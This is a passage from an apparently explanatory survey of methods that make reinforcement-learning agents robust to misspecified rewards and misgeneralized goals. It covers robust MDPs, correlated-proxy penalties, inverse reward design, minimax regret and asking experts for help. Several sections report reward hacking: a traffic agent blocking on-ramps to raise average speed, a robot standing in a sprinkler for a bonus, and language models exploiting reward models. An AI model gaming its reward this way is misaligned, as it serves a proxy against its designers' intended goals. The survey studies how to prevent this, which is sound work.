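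Papers on this subject often call the supplied reward a proxy reward because it may only approximate what the designer wants. A proxy goal differs in that an agent can learn one even when the supplied reward is correct.

### Uncertain rewards as a penalty

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that planning for the worst reward in a set is the same as planning for the nominal reward with a penalty subtracted in each state. The penalty depends on how the policy divides its probability among the actions there. Suppose the set in each state is a ball, meaning all lists of action rewards within a straight-line distance α of the nominal list. The worst-case reward in that state is then

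average nominal reward − α × ‖π‖

where ‖π‖ is the norm of the policy in that state, the square root of the sum of its squared action probabilities. The norm is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for one that tosses a coin between two.

The adversary does the most damage by lowering each action's reward in proportion to how often the policy takes it, so it can do less damage to a policy that spreads its choices across actions. The table shows this for two actions with nominal rewards of 10 and 9 and a radius of 5.

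| Policy | Average nominal reward | Penalty | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Always the second action | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Each action half the time | 9.5 | 3.54 | 5.96 |
| First action with probability 4/7 | 9.57 | 3.57 | 6 |

No policy does better than the one in the last row. Against it, the adversary lowers the two rewards by 4 and 3, which leaves both actions with a reward of 6. These reductions use the whole radius, because √(4² + 3²) = 5.

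Mixing helps here because the adversary has one budget for the whole state. If it could lower each action's reward by 5 separately, the actions would be worth 5 and 4, and the agent should always take the first. In an extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) confirm that robust agents don't need to randomize when the set is sa-rectangular. If the separate budgets are also equal everywhere and the task never ends, the adversary lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one.

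The penalty makes planning much faster because it removes the need to search for the worst model at every step. In a 5-by-5 grid world with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman and colleagues evaluated one policy in 0.02 seconds with penalties and 54.8 seconds with a standard robust method, and both methods gave the same values. Uncertain transitions require a second penalty, which also depends on the values of the states, so a penalty on the policy alone covers only uncertain rewards.

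Many learning algorithms already contain a similar term. Soft actor-critic, on which Ding and colleagues built their swapping method, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. Derman and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Eysenbach and Levine that relates maximum-entropy training to robustness against changes in rewards or transitions. Derman and colleagues also derive a reward set that corresponds to the entropy bonus, and this set changes with the policy. The bonus therefore gives some robustness to reward changes, but the designer does not choose which changes.

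### Why a ball represents a rival goal badly

A large enough ball around the intended reward contains any given proxy goal, but this is of little use, as the author's own argument below shows.

In a hypothetical version of CoinRun, the agent stands at a fork and can fetch the coin on one side, touch the wall on the other, or stay put. The supplied reward gives 10 for the coin, the rival reward gives 10 for the wall, and both give 0 for every other action. The Euclidean distance between the two reward vectors is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, so a ball around the supplied reward needs at least this radius to contain the rival.

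But the ball extends equally far in every direction, so it also contains a reward under which the coin is worth nothing and the other two actions earn about −7.1 each, because √(10² + 7.1² + 7.1²) is also about 14.1. A designer who wanted the agent to fetch a coin could not plausibly have meant this reward.

Such rewards determine what a robust agent does. By the penalty formula, the agent's best policy for this ball is to fetch the coin with probability 2/3, touch the wall with probability 1/6 and stay put with probability 1/6. Its worst-case reward is about −3.3. The agent touches the wall no more often than it stays put, even though the set contains the wall goal. If the set contained only the two sensible rewards, the agent would choose the coin and the wall with probability 1/2 each and earn 5 on average under either reward. The next section describes methods that plan with a list of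 candidate goals in this way.

A smaller ball does not solve the problem. With a radius of 10 or less, the best policy always fetches the coin, as it would without any uncertainty. With a radius between 10 and 14.1, the agent mixes in the other two actions equally, even though the wall goal is not yet in the set.

A ball around the proxy reward can also be too small to cover realistic mistakes in it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found in *Correlated Proxies* that the proxy and intended rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so no fixed radius covers the difference. In a traffic simulation, for example, an agent controlled a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed, and the two go together in ordinary traffic. An agent trained on speed, however, used its cars to block the on-ramps, so highway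 traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

### Rewards that agree during familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a reward because it matches their aims under some usual pattern of behaviour. They represent this pattern with a reference policy, such as a model of human driving. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The supplied reward is r-correlated with the intended one if the two have a correlation of r > 0 over the reference policy's occupancy measure. A correlation of 1 means the two rewards rise and fall together exactly.

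This condition lets the rewards differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches. It also provides a threshold for reward hacking, which occurs when a policy trained on the supplied reward earns less of the intended reward than the reference policy does.

To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues propose occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which maximizes

average supplied reward − λ × √χ²

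Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy, and their theory sets λ to √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the supplied reward. If the new policy is restricted to a third of the reference policy's behavior, in the same proportions, χ² is 2, and if it is restricted to a quarter, χ² is 3.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward learned from human preferences, usually penalizes differences between action probabilities instead. This penalty can miss a gradual change. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin looks similar to the reference policy at each step, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes the glucose level, so it reflects the difference.

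### The worst reward with a given correlation

ORPO trains on one supplied reward and a penalty. Max-Min, the method in Liu, Sun and Zheng's *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), instead lets an adversary choose any reward whose correlation with the supplied one is r. The average and standard deviation of the adversary's reward under the reference policy are fixed. Their values do not affect which policy is best, so the simplest choice is to scale all rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

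The worst case then follows in four steps:

1. Every reward in the set equals r times the supplied reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with the supplied reward. The adversary can choose only this remainder.
2. Let m be the new policy's average supplied reward. The first part contributes r × m, whatever the adversary does.
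3. The adversary makes the remainder low where the new policy spends more time than the reference policy and high where it spends less. The size of the difference between the two policies is χ². Of this, m² lies in the direction of the supplied reward, which step 2 has already counted. The adversary can exploit at most the rest, χ² − m².
4. The lowest possible average of the remainder is therefore −√(χ² − m²).

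Together these give

worst-case reward = r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

The reference policy averages 0 under every reward in the set, so this is also the new policy's smallest possible improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the intended reward. The guarantee holds if the intended reward is in the set and the new policy does only what the reference policy sometimes does.

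The adversary has one budget for all states, so the set is not rectangular. Planning with sets of linked transition rules can be very hard, but here the transition rule is known and the adversary's choice has an exact formula.

With r = 0.8 and m = 1, a χ² of 2 guarantees an improvement of 0.8 − 0.6 × √1 = 0.2. A χ² of 3 gives 0.8 − 0.6 × √2, or about −0.05, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a lower bound for ORPO. In this notation, it is (m − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r. The table compares the two bounds for the same r and m.

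| χ² | Max-Min bound | ORPO bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −0.24 | −0.25 |

The Max-Min bound is the exact worst case, so it is never lower than the other bound. But both bounds reach zero at the same point, χ² = m² / (1 − r²), or about 2.78 in this example, so they guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies. They differ mainly in how much improvement they guarantee for a policy that moves away from the reference policy only as far as the supplied reward requires.

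When the correlation is weak, few policies qualify. χ² is always at least m², and with r = 0.3 it may be at most about 1.10 times m². With r = 0.9, the limit is about 5.3 times m².

The designer does not need to know the correlation r exactly. For any policy that earns at least as much proxy reward as the reference policy, the bound rises with r, so a guarantee calculated for r = 0.8 also holds for every stronger correlation. Overestimating r is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the intended reward function may then be worse for the policy than any the adversary considered.

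### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO on the traffic and diabetes tasks and on three others. In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the supplied reward leaves out their political downsides. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the supplied reward includes a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. In the RLHF task, the supplied reward comes from a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the intended reward.

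The table gives the median intended reward over five training runs, using each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and diabetes are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities (Kullback–Leibler) | ORPO (chi-squared) | Trained on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
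| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agents did much worse than the reference policy in every task. ORPO beat the reference policy in all of them and recovered most of the possible gain in the diabetes task, but only a small part in the pandemic task. In RLHF, each complete response counts as a single action, so the two kinds of penalty differ only in the distance measure. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an agent on the larger reward model because they found that an agent could exploit it too.

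These results show how well ORPO can perform when the penalty strength is well chosen. In practice, designers cannot use the intended reward to choose that strength, as Liu and colleagues point out, because they would not need a proxy if they could measure the intended reward.

Liu and colleagues used the same five tasks. For each task, they tried several values of r and kept the one with the best expected worst-case return: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for diabetes, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and RLHF. They report that their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and remained competitive on the supplied and intended rewards. In RLHF, they also compared their method with training on an ensemble of reward models, which gave only a limited improvement over the reference policy and a lower worst-case return.

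Some of the advantage over ORPO comes from estimating χ² more accurately. Both methods estimate it with a classifier that learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. In the original ORPO code, the classifier received so little training that its error in the traffic task stayed at about its starting value of 1.4. Liu and colleagues trained it longer, which reduced the error to below 0.2. With the improved classifier, ORPO also had better worst-case returns, and its policies spent much less time on unfamiliar combinations of state and action.

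The worst-case comparison also favours Max-Min, because it scores policies on the quantity that Max-Min maximizes. Liu and colleagues ran a separate test that reduces this concern. For each of several values of r, they drew 1,000 random rewards with that correlation and measured how the trained policies performed on them. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. As the correlation fell, the methods' averages moved closer together and the variance grew.

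### Rewards built from known features

The set of all correlated rewards includes many implausible ones. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a linear variant, in which every reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer lists. In the traffic task, the supplied reward is a weighted sum of speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can change only the weights, which cannot be negative, and it must keep the correlation at r.

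The worst-case weights show the designer which features a policy is most vulnerable to. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the linear variant did best when the adversary could choose only rewards built from the listed features, and Max-Min came second. When the evaluation used features from the intended reward, some of which were new to the agents, the linear variant lost much of this advantage, while Max-Min did hardly any worse. Designers therefore cannot expect the linear variant to protect against features they leave off the list, such as political cost.

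Defining the uncertainty set by a list of features would describe the rival goal in CoinRun much better than a ball around the proxy reward does. Suppose the features are touching the coin and touching the wall, and that they always occur together under the reference policy. The correlation then constrains only the sum of their weights. The adversary can divide that sum in any way, from all on the coin to all on the wall, but it can never make either weight negative.

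However, the published algorithm cannot use this set. It first rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated under the reference policy, which is impossible when two features always have the same values under that policy. It also constrains the rescaled weights to be non-negative, which does not guarantee that the original weights are non-negative. Finally, the designer would need to have listed the wall as a feature.

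### Where the reference policy never goes

Liu and colleagues state that, in their set, the correlation, average and standard deviation do not constrain the reward in states the reference policy never visits. The adversary can make the reward arbitrarily low there, so a strictly robust agent has to avoid those states completely. Chi-squared sets of transition rules, by contrast, exclude events that the nominal model rules out.

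State-action pairs that the reference policy rarely visits are nearly as restrictive. If the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time on a pair and the new policy spends 10%, that pair alone adds about 0.1²/0.001 = 10 to χ². In the example with r = 0.8 and m = 1, the guarantee holds only up to χ² = 2.78.

An agent may still enter unfamiliar states that the classifier fails to recognize as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues found no unfamiliar combinations in the pandemic and diabetes tasks, but they note that the classifier may have missed rare events. When a policy did visit unfamiliar states, they reported how much time it spent there and left those runs out of its worst-case return, so the worst-case figures describe behaviour only in familiar situations.

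Avoiding unfamiliar states is a sensible response to the traffic problem, because the on-ramps get blocked only if the agent blocks them. In CoinRun, however, the game moves the coin before the agent takes its first step, so the agent is in an unfamiliar situation whatever it does, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Acting like the reference policy would still help if that policy fetched the coin after it was moved, as a person asked to collect coins would. But in the traffic and pandemic tasks, the reference policies were trained to imitate recorded behaviour. An imitator that had only seen people play levels with the coin at the end could just as well have learned to run to the right as to fetch the coin.

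### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

These methods protect against errors in the supplied reward, so they address reward hacking but not goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct.

If the supplied reward is right, r is 1 in the formula for the correlated set, so the penalty disappears and the worst-case reward is m. Max-Min training is then the same as ordinary training on the supplied reward, and in CoinRun ordinary training produced agents that ran past the coin.

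Choosing a smaller r out of caution does not help either. When the coin is always at the end, a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end can have the same occupancy measure, and so the same average reward and penalty.

The protection does carry over when the misgeneralization occurs in a learned reward. Suppose a reward model learns from human ratings of a language model's answers, and the better answers in the data also tend to be longer. The reward model may then reward length. Its scores match human judgement on familiar answers but not on very long ones, so a language model trained on them will pursue the wrong goal because its reward is wrong. This fits the assumptions of a correlated set, with the language model before this training as the reference policy. In the RLHF task, the result rose from 9.16 without a penalty to 16.94 with one, which is evidence that the approach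 can work in such cases.

It can also help when an agent would have to leave familiar behaviour to reach a situation where the goals conflict. For example, a CoinRun level could have a hidden passage that leads to the wall without passing the coin, and the reference policy might never use it. The correct reward discourages an agent from taking the passage, but only in proportion to how often it does so. An agent that takes it in one game out of a thousand loses a thousandth of its reward. The exact chi-squared penalty is infinite however rarely the agent takes the passage, although an estimated penalty would be finite. Neither the reward nor the penalty has any effect if the agent never tries the passage during training.

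A correlated set would be difficult to combine with the regret-based methods that worked in the mazes, because those methods can magnify rare errors in the reward. The bound for correlated rewards applies to any change in how often situations occur, whether the agent or an adversary causes it. If an adversary raises the share of distinguishing levels from 0.1% to 50%, and the states show which kind of level the agent is in, χ² is at least about 249. Even with r = 0.99 and m = 1, the guarantee holds only up to a χ² of about 50. So a high correlation in ordinary levels is not enough reason to trust the reward in the rare levels that regret-based training relies on most.

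## Inverse reward design: planning for several candidate goals

A designer usually checks a reward function against the situations they have in mind. Other reward functions might lead to equally good behaviour there but different behaviour elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent treat the supplied reward as evidence about the intended one and plan for every reward that fits this evidence.

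The resulting uncertainty set can contain both the intended goal and a proxy goal, because training gave no reason to prefer either. The agent cannot tell from the set which goal is right, so it needs a rule for acting when the two conflict or a way to get more information.

### Inferring the intended reward

In this method, a reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the environment. If φ lists how often a route meets each feature, such as dirt or grass, the route's reward is w·φ, the sum of each weight times its count. The designer has intended weights w* in mind but supplies weights w̃ after considering a training environment M. The method assumes that the designer is more likely to supply a reward if the behaviour it produces in M scores well under the intended reward:

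P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp( β × w*·φ̃ )

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some candidate w is the intended reward:

P(w* = w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp( β × w·φ̃ ) / Z(w)

The prior, P(w), is the probability of candidate w before the designer supplied a reward. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have supplied. The resulting distribution over candidates is the posterior.

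In a constructed example, a robot can reach its target by a detour over dirt or directly over grass. The designer can supply a reward that produces the detour or one that produces the direct route. If the designer dislikes grass, the detour is worth 10 and the direct route 7. If the designer does not mind grass, the detour is worth 9 and the direct route 10. With β = 1, a designer who dislikes grass supplies the detour reward with probability e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁷), or about 0.95, and one who does not mind grass supplies it with probability of about 0.27. If both attitudes were equally likely beforehand, observing the detour reward raises the probability that the designer dislikes grass from 50% to 78%.

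Suppose the robot may later encounter lava, which the training environment does not contain. Every route in training has a lava count of zero, so the weight on lava does not affect the exponential or Z(w). Two candidates that differ only in this weight keep the relative probability they had in the prior. The robot therefore cannot conclude that lava is harmless just because the supplied reward does not penalize it.

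Calculating Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have supplied. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling rewards or by treating the behaviour that the supplied reward produces in training as if it were β human demonstrations.

### The lava experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps had 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava.

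In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. In another version, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but during testing lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The two sensors resemble the coin and the wall in CoinRun.

Two harder versions had no feature for lava and described each square by 50 numbers that depended on its terrain. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to 1,000 examples of these terrains. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to label each square and based the reward on its labels.

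Robots that planned with the posterior entered lava less often than robots that took the supplied reward literally. The robots using the posterior avoided lava reliably in the two simpler versions, and about as reliably when the designer had fitted the reward directly to the 50 numbers. Both kinds of robot did much worse with the classifier, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The paper shows the rates only as bar charts.

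### Planning for the worst candidate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot cautious by drawing a sample of candidate rewards from the posterior and choosing the route with the highest reward under the worst of them. Maximizing the average reward over all candidates would not make it cautious, because that is the same as planning for one reward with the average weights, so how much the candidates differ has no effect.

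"Inverse Reward Design" compares picking the worst candidate once for the whole route with picking it separately at every step, as the adversary does in a rectangular set. Picking it at every step was substantially more reliable. The paper suggests that this may be because different candidates in the sample can then penalize different bad terrains, whereas picking once requires a single candidate that penalizes all of them.

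The planner also needs a reference point for comparing rewards across candidates, because adding a constant to every outcome under one candidate doesn't change that candidate's best route but can change which candidate gives a route the lowest reward. Measuring reward relative to the typical route in training worked best in these experiments. Another option is to give the starting position the same value under every candidate, which makes the robot stay there if the candidates disagree strongly about everything else.

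Caution works here because the robot can usually find a route like those in training. But in a CoinRun level where the coin has been moved, staying at the start earns nothing under either goal, so the agent has to choose between them.

### Why this set contains the rival goal

The posterior, unlike a ball around the supplied reward, is wide only where training left the reward undetermined. Levels where the coin and the wall coincide give evidence only about the sum of their weights, as with correlated rewards built from features, so a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for the wall fits as well as the reverse. A reward of 0 for both fits badly, because a designer who valued neither would have had little reason to reward finishing the level.

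The plan still depends on which candidate rewards the prior allows. A reward of 20 for the coin and −10 for the wall also sums to 10, as does −10 for the coin and 20 for the wall. If the prior allows both candidates, a worst-case planner that must pick a single route will stand still, because either object might have a reward of −10. A planner that can choose between the two at random with equal probability gets an average reward of 5 under every candidate whose weights sum to 10.

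### Choosing between two goals

In another constructed example, two candidate goals remain and the agent can satisfy only one. Getting the coin gives a reward of 10 under the coin goal, reaching the wall gives 4 under the wall goal, and each gives 0 under the other goal. If the agent goes for the coin with probability p and for the wall otherwise, its expected return is 10p under the coin goal and 4(1 − p) under the wall goal. Its regret is 10(1 − p) under the coin goal and 4p under the wall goal.

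Maximin return makes the two returns equal, which gives p = 4/14. Minimax regret makes the two regrets equal, which gives p = 10/14.

| Rule | Probability of going for the coin | Return under the coin goal | Return under the wall goal | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return, goals equally likely | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Maximin return | 0.29 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 7.14 |
| Minimax regret | 0.71 | 7.14 | 1.14 | 2.86 |

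Under maximin return, the agent favours the wall because the wall gives less reward, so the agent must go there more often to collect as much as from the coin. Under minimax regret, the agent favours the coin because it would lose more reward by ignoring the coin goal if that goal were the right one.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to MDPs with an imprecise reward, where the designer knows only a set of possible reward functions. Whichever of these is correct, no other policy can outperform the chosen policy by more than the chosen policy's highest regret, which is 2.86 in this example. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin return too conservative.

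Minimax regret also needs no reference point. If both outcomes paid 6 more under the wall goal, the best action for each goal would stay the same, but the maximin probability of going for the coin would rise from 0.29 to 0.71. The regret rule would still give 0.71. Both rules, however, depend on the scale of the rewards, so someone has to decide how much each goal matters relative to the other. If instead the wall paid 40 rather than 4, the probability of going for the coin would be 0.2 under minimax regret and 0.8 under maximin return.

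Some agents cannot randomize. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), a study of how to assign treatments, gives a rule for this case. A treatment should be used if the sum of its best and worst possible effects is positive. Going for the coin instead of the wall gains 10 or loses 4. The sum is 6, so the agent should go for the coin.

Neither maximin return nor minimax regret depends on how probable each goal is, so neither answer would change if the coin goal were 99% likely. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) uses these probabilities. It maximizes a mixture of average return and conditional value at risk, the measure that Xie and colleagues used, and the user sets the weight on each.

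Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin return. Solving it step by step would let the adversary change the reward at every step, so Regan and Boutilier solve for the whole policy at once. Their exact method is feasible only for small problems, but an approximation had an average error well under 10%. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) studies minimax regret for a finite list of MDPs, which may differ in their rewards, transition rules and starting states. Such a list could include both rival goals and different coin positions.

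### When the set affects behaviour

Suppose a designer trains a CoinRun agent for the worse case of two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the wall at the end of the level, but the coin is at the end of every training level. Each policy then has the same return and the same regret under both goals, so training on both is equivalent to ordinary training on one. It does not discourage the agent from running past the coin when the coin is later moved.

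The agent can also benefit from a set of goals by keeping the set and planning with it in the new situation, as the lava robot did, or by training on levels where the candidates disagree, even if nobody knows which one is right.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give some evidence that the timing of an agent's first training on such levels matters. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then offered them pairs of objects they had not seen together. The training objective did not determine these choices, but the agents chose fairly consistently. A ranking of objects fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others.

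Some agents then trained on a second target. They kept their preferences from the first stage even when the new target lacked the preferred features. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued the second target's other feature much less than they would have otherwise. Adding distinguishing levels late in training may therefore work less well than including them from the start. The evidence is indirect, because the old target never appeared beside the new one in the second stage, so the agents lost no reward by keeping the old preference.

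### Generating candidate goals in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested ACE, an algorithm that generates the candidate goals itself, in *CoinRun*. An agent first trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, recording images from the first 50 time steps of each without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end.

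A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two candidate rewards. For another agent, a person saw an image of what each candidate rewarded and picked the correct candidate. This agent then trained on the chosen reward for 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moves to the right | 55.50% |
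| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The person's single choice between two images raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points over the prudent agent. In one level, the agent using the chosen candidate goal went back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. This behavior is better evidence of a changed goal than the success rate, which includes coins collected by accident.

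The method still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the paper does not report how well an agent trained on the true reward would have done. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. It needs images from the new levels, so it cannot prepare an agent before the candidate goals diverge.

### Asking useful questions

In the constructed example, an agent that could ask which goal is right would have no regret apart from the penalty for asking. Under minimax regret, it should ask whenever that penalty is less than 2.86.

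Regan and Boutilier use regret to choose the questions. Each question is whether the reward for an action in some state is at least a given number. Their method favours questions about rewards that are very uncertain and that affect either the current policy or the policy that would outperform it most. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the reward ranges, remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy.

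In a larger computing resource allocation problem with 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The method asked about 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% for a similar method based on maximin return.

Questions are unavoidable when the existing evidence allows too large a loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure this loss for rewards learned from demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback. They consider every reward that fits the feedback and calculate the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can achieve. When the task is planning in an environment with new dynamics, the loss is regret. In the coin-and-wall example, the smallest worst-case regret is 2.86. A designer who cannot accept that much regret needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

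Designers can also provide evidence from more environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets them write a separate reward for each training environment and combines the rewards into one posterior. If the coin were moved in one environment, the reward written for that environment could distinguish between the two goals. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead starts with one imperfect reward and corrects it using preferences between examples of behaviour. Its regret bound assumes that both the reference policy and the policy trained on the repaired reward could still be optimal given the evidence so far.

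### Asking an expert in unfamiliar states

An agent can also ask an expert what to do, without listing candidate goals. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one CoinRun agent on levels with the coin at the end and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins and let it hand individual decisions to the expert.

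In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. It got more coins this way, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. A second group used an anomaly detector on either the screen image or the agent's internal features. These methods did better, especially with the internal features, but asking at random times did about as well as the best of them. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had missed the coin.

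The researchers trained two more systems to decide when to ask, this time in levels with moved coins, to find out how much better an agent could do. Both did far better than random asking. The system that saw the screen asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The system that saw only the first agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second system asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

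Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. The critic's estimates in Langosco and colleagues' original experiment support this, although how often their agents skipped the coin suggests that it had some influence. If an agent has no representation of the coin, a method that uses only its internal features cannot reliably detect that the coin has moved.

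*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask in 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. The best methods often performed far worse than a system trained directly under the test conditions. The benchmark's CoinRun levels were harder in the test than in training, but the coin was still at the end of the level, so those results concern lost skill more than wrong goals.

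Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that asking for help can work even when some mistakes are permanent. Their agent's total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the time it spends acting, so it asks less and less often. The agent transfers what it learns between similar states, so one that did not notice the coin might treat a level with a moved coin as familiar and fail to ask.

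### When the right goal is missing

Planning for several goals offers no guarantee if the intended goal is not among them. If the only candidates are touching the wall and running right, an agent can have low regret under both and still ignore the coin. Lazzati and Metelli's measure would not reveal the problem, because it covers only rewards in the set.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation of the intended reward. Their tests without a lava feature partly address this limitation. Some combinations of the 50 numbers penalized lava even though nobody had listed it as something to avoid, so a broad set of features can cover a goal that the designer forgot. But if the robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three colours would probably not represent the intended reward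 well.

The set can include rewards that the designer could not have written down. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any space of intended rewards for which the agent has a prior and can approximately calculate a posterior. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) begins with a guided procedure for working out which outcomes matter in a task. It then keeps every weighting of those outcomes that fits the designer's stated preferences and uses further questions to narrow the range. These rewards would still leave out any outcome that nobody mentions during the procedure.

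Adding more candidate goals as a precaution makes the agent more cautious. Suppose we add a third goal to the coin-and-wall example, under which standing still earns a reward of 4 and everything else earns 0. The maximin probability of going for the coin falls from 0.29 to 0.17. Under minimax regret it falls only from 0.71 to 0.67, but the highest regret rises from 2.86 to 3.33. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a similar drawback in their own method, where a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain because it might be lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

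An expert can help even if the intended goal is not among the candidates, provided the agent asks in time. An agent that asks at random does not need to recognize what has changed, which may be why random asking did so well in CoinRun. But random asking also uses the expert's time in states where the agent would have acted correctly anyway.

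## Testing agents on the worst environment variant

Designers still have to check which goal an agent learned, whichever method they used to train it. An agent that learned the wrong goal can still get a high average test score if it fails only in rare situations. Designers can instead divide the test into variants of the environment and look at the agent's score on the variant where it does worst.

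Researchers have used this approach with image and text classifiers, where it works well if someone knows which misleading feature to look for. An agent's worst return is harder to interpret, because the agent may be pursuing the wrong goal, it may have lost its skills, or the variant may be impossible. A useful test therefore has to record more than the return.

### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. A classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds in the training data appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can get most of those images right from the background alone. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has only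 56 of the 4,795 training images.

An ordinary classifier labelled 97.3% of new images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The gap was larger in CelebA, where the task was to recognize hair colour in celebrity photographs and the misleading feature was gender. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a classifier for its worst group:

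minimize over θ the maximum over groups g of the average loss in group g

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, and the loss measures how wrong its answers are. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups. No mixture has a higher loss than its worst group, so checking each group separately is enough to find the worst case. The designer has to label the groups in the training data, but the classifier doesn't need these labels after training.

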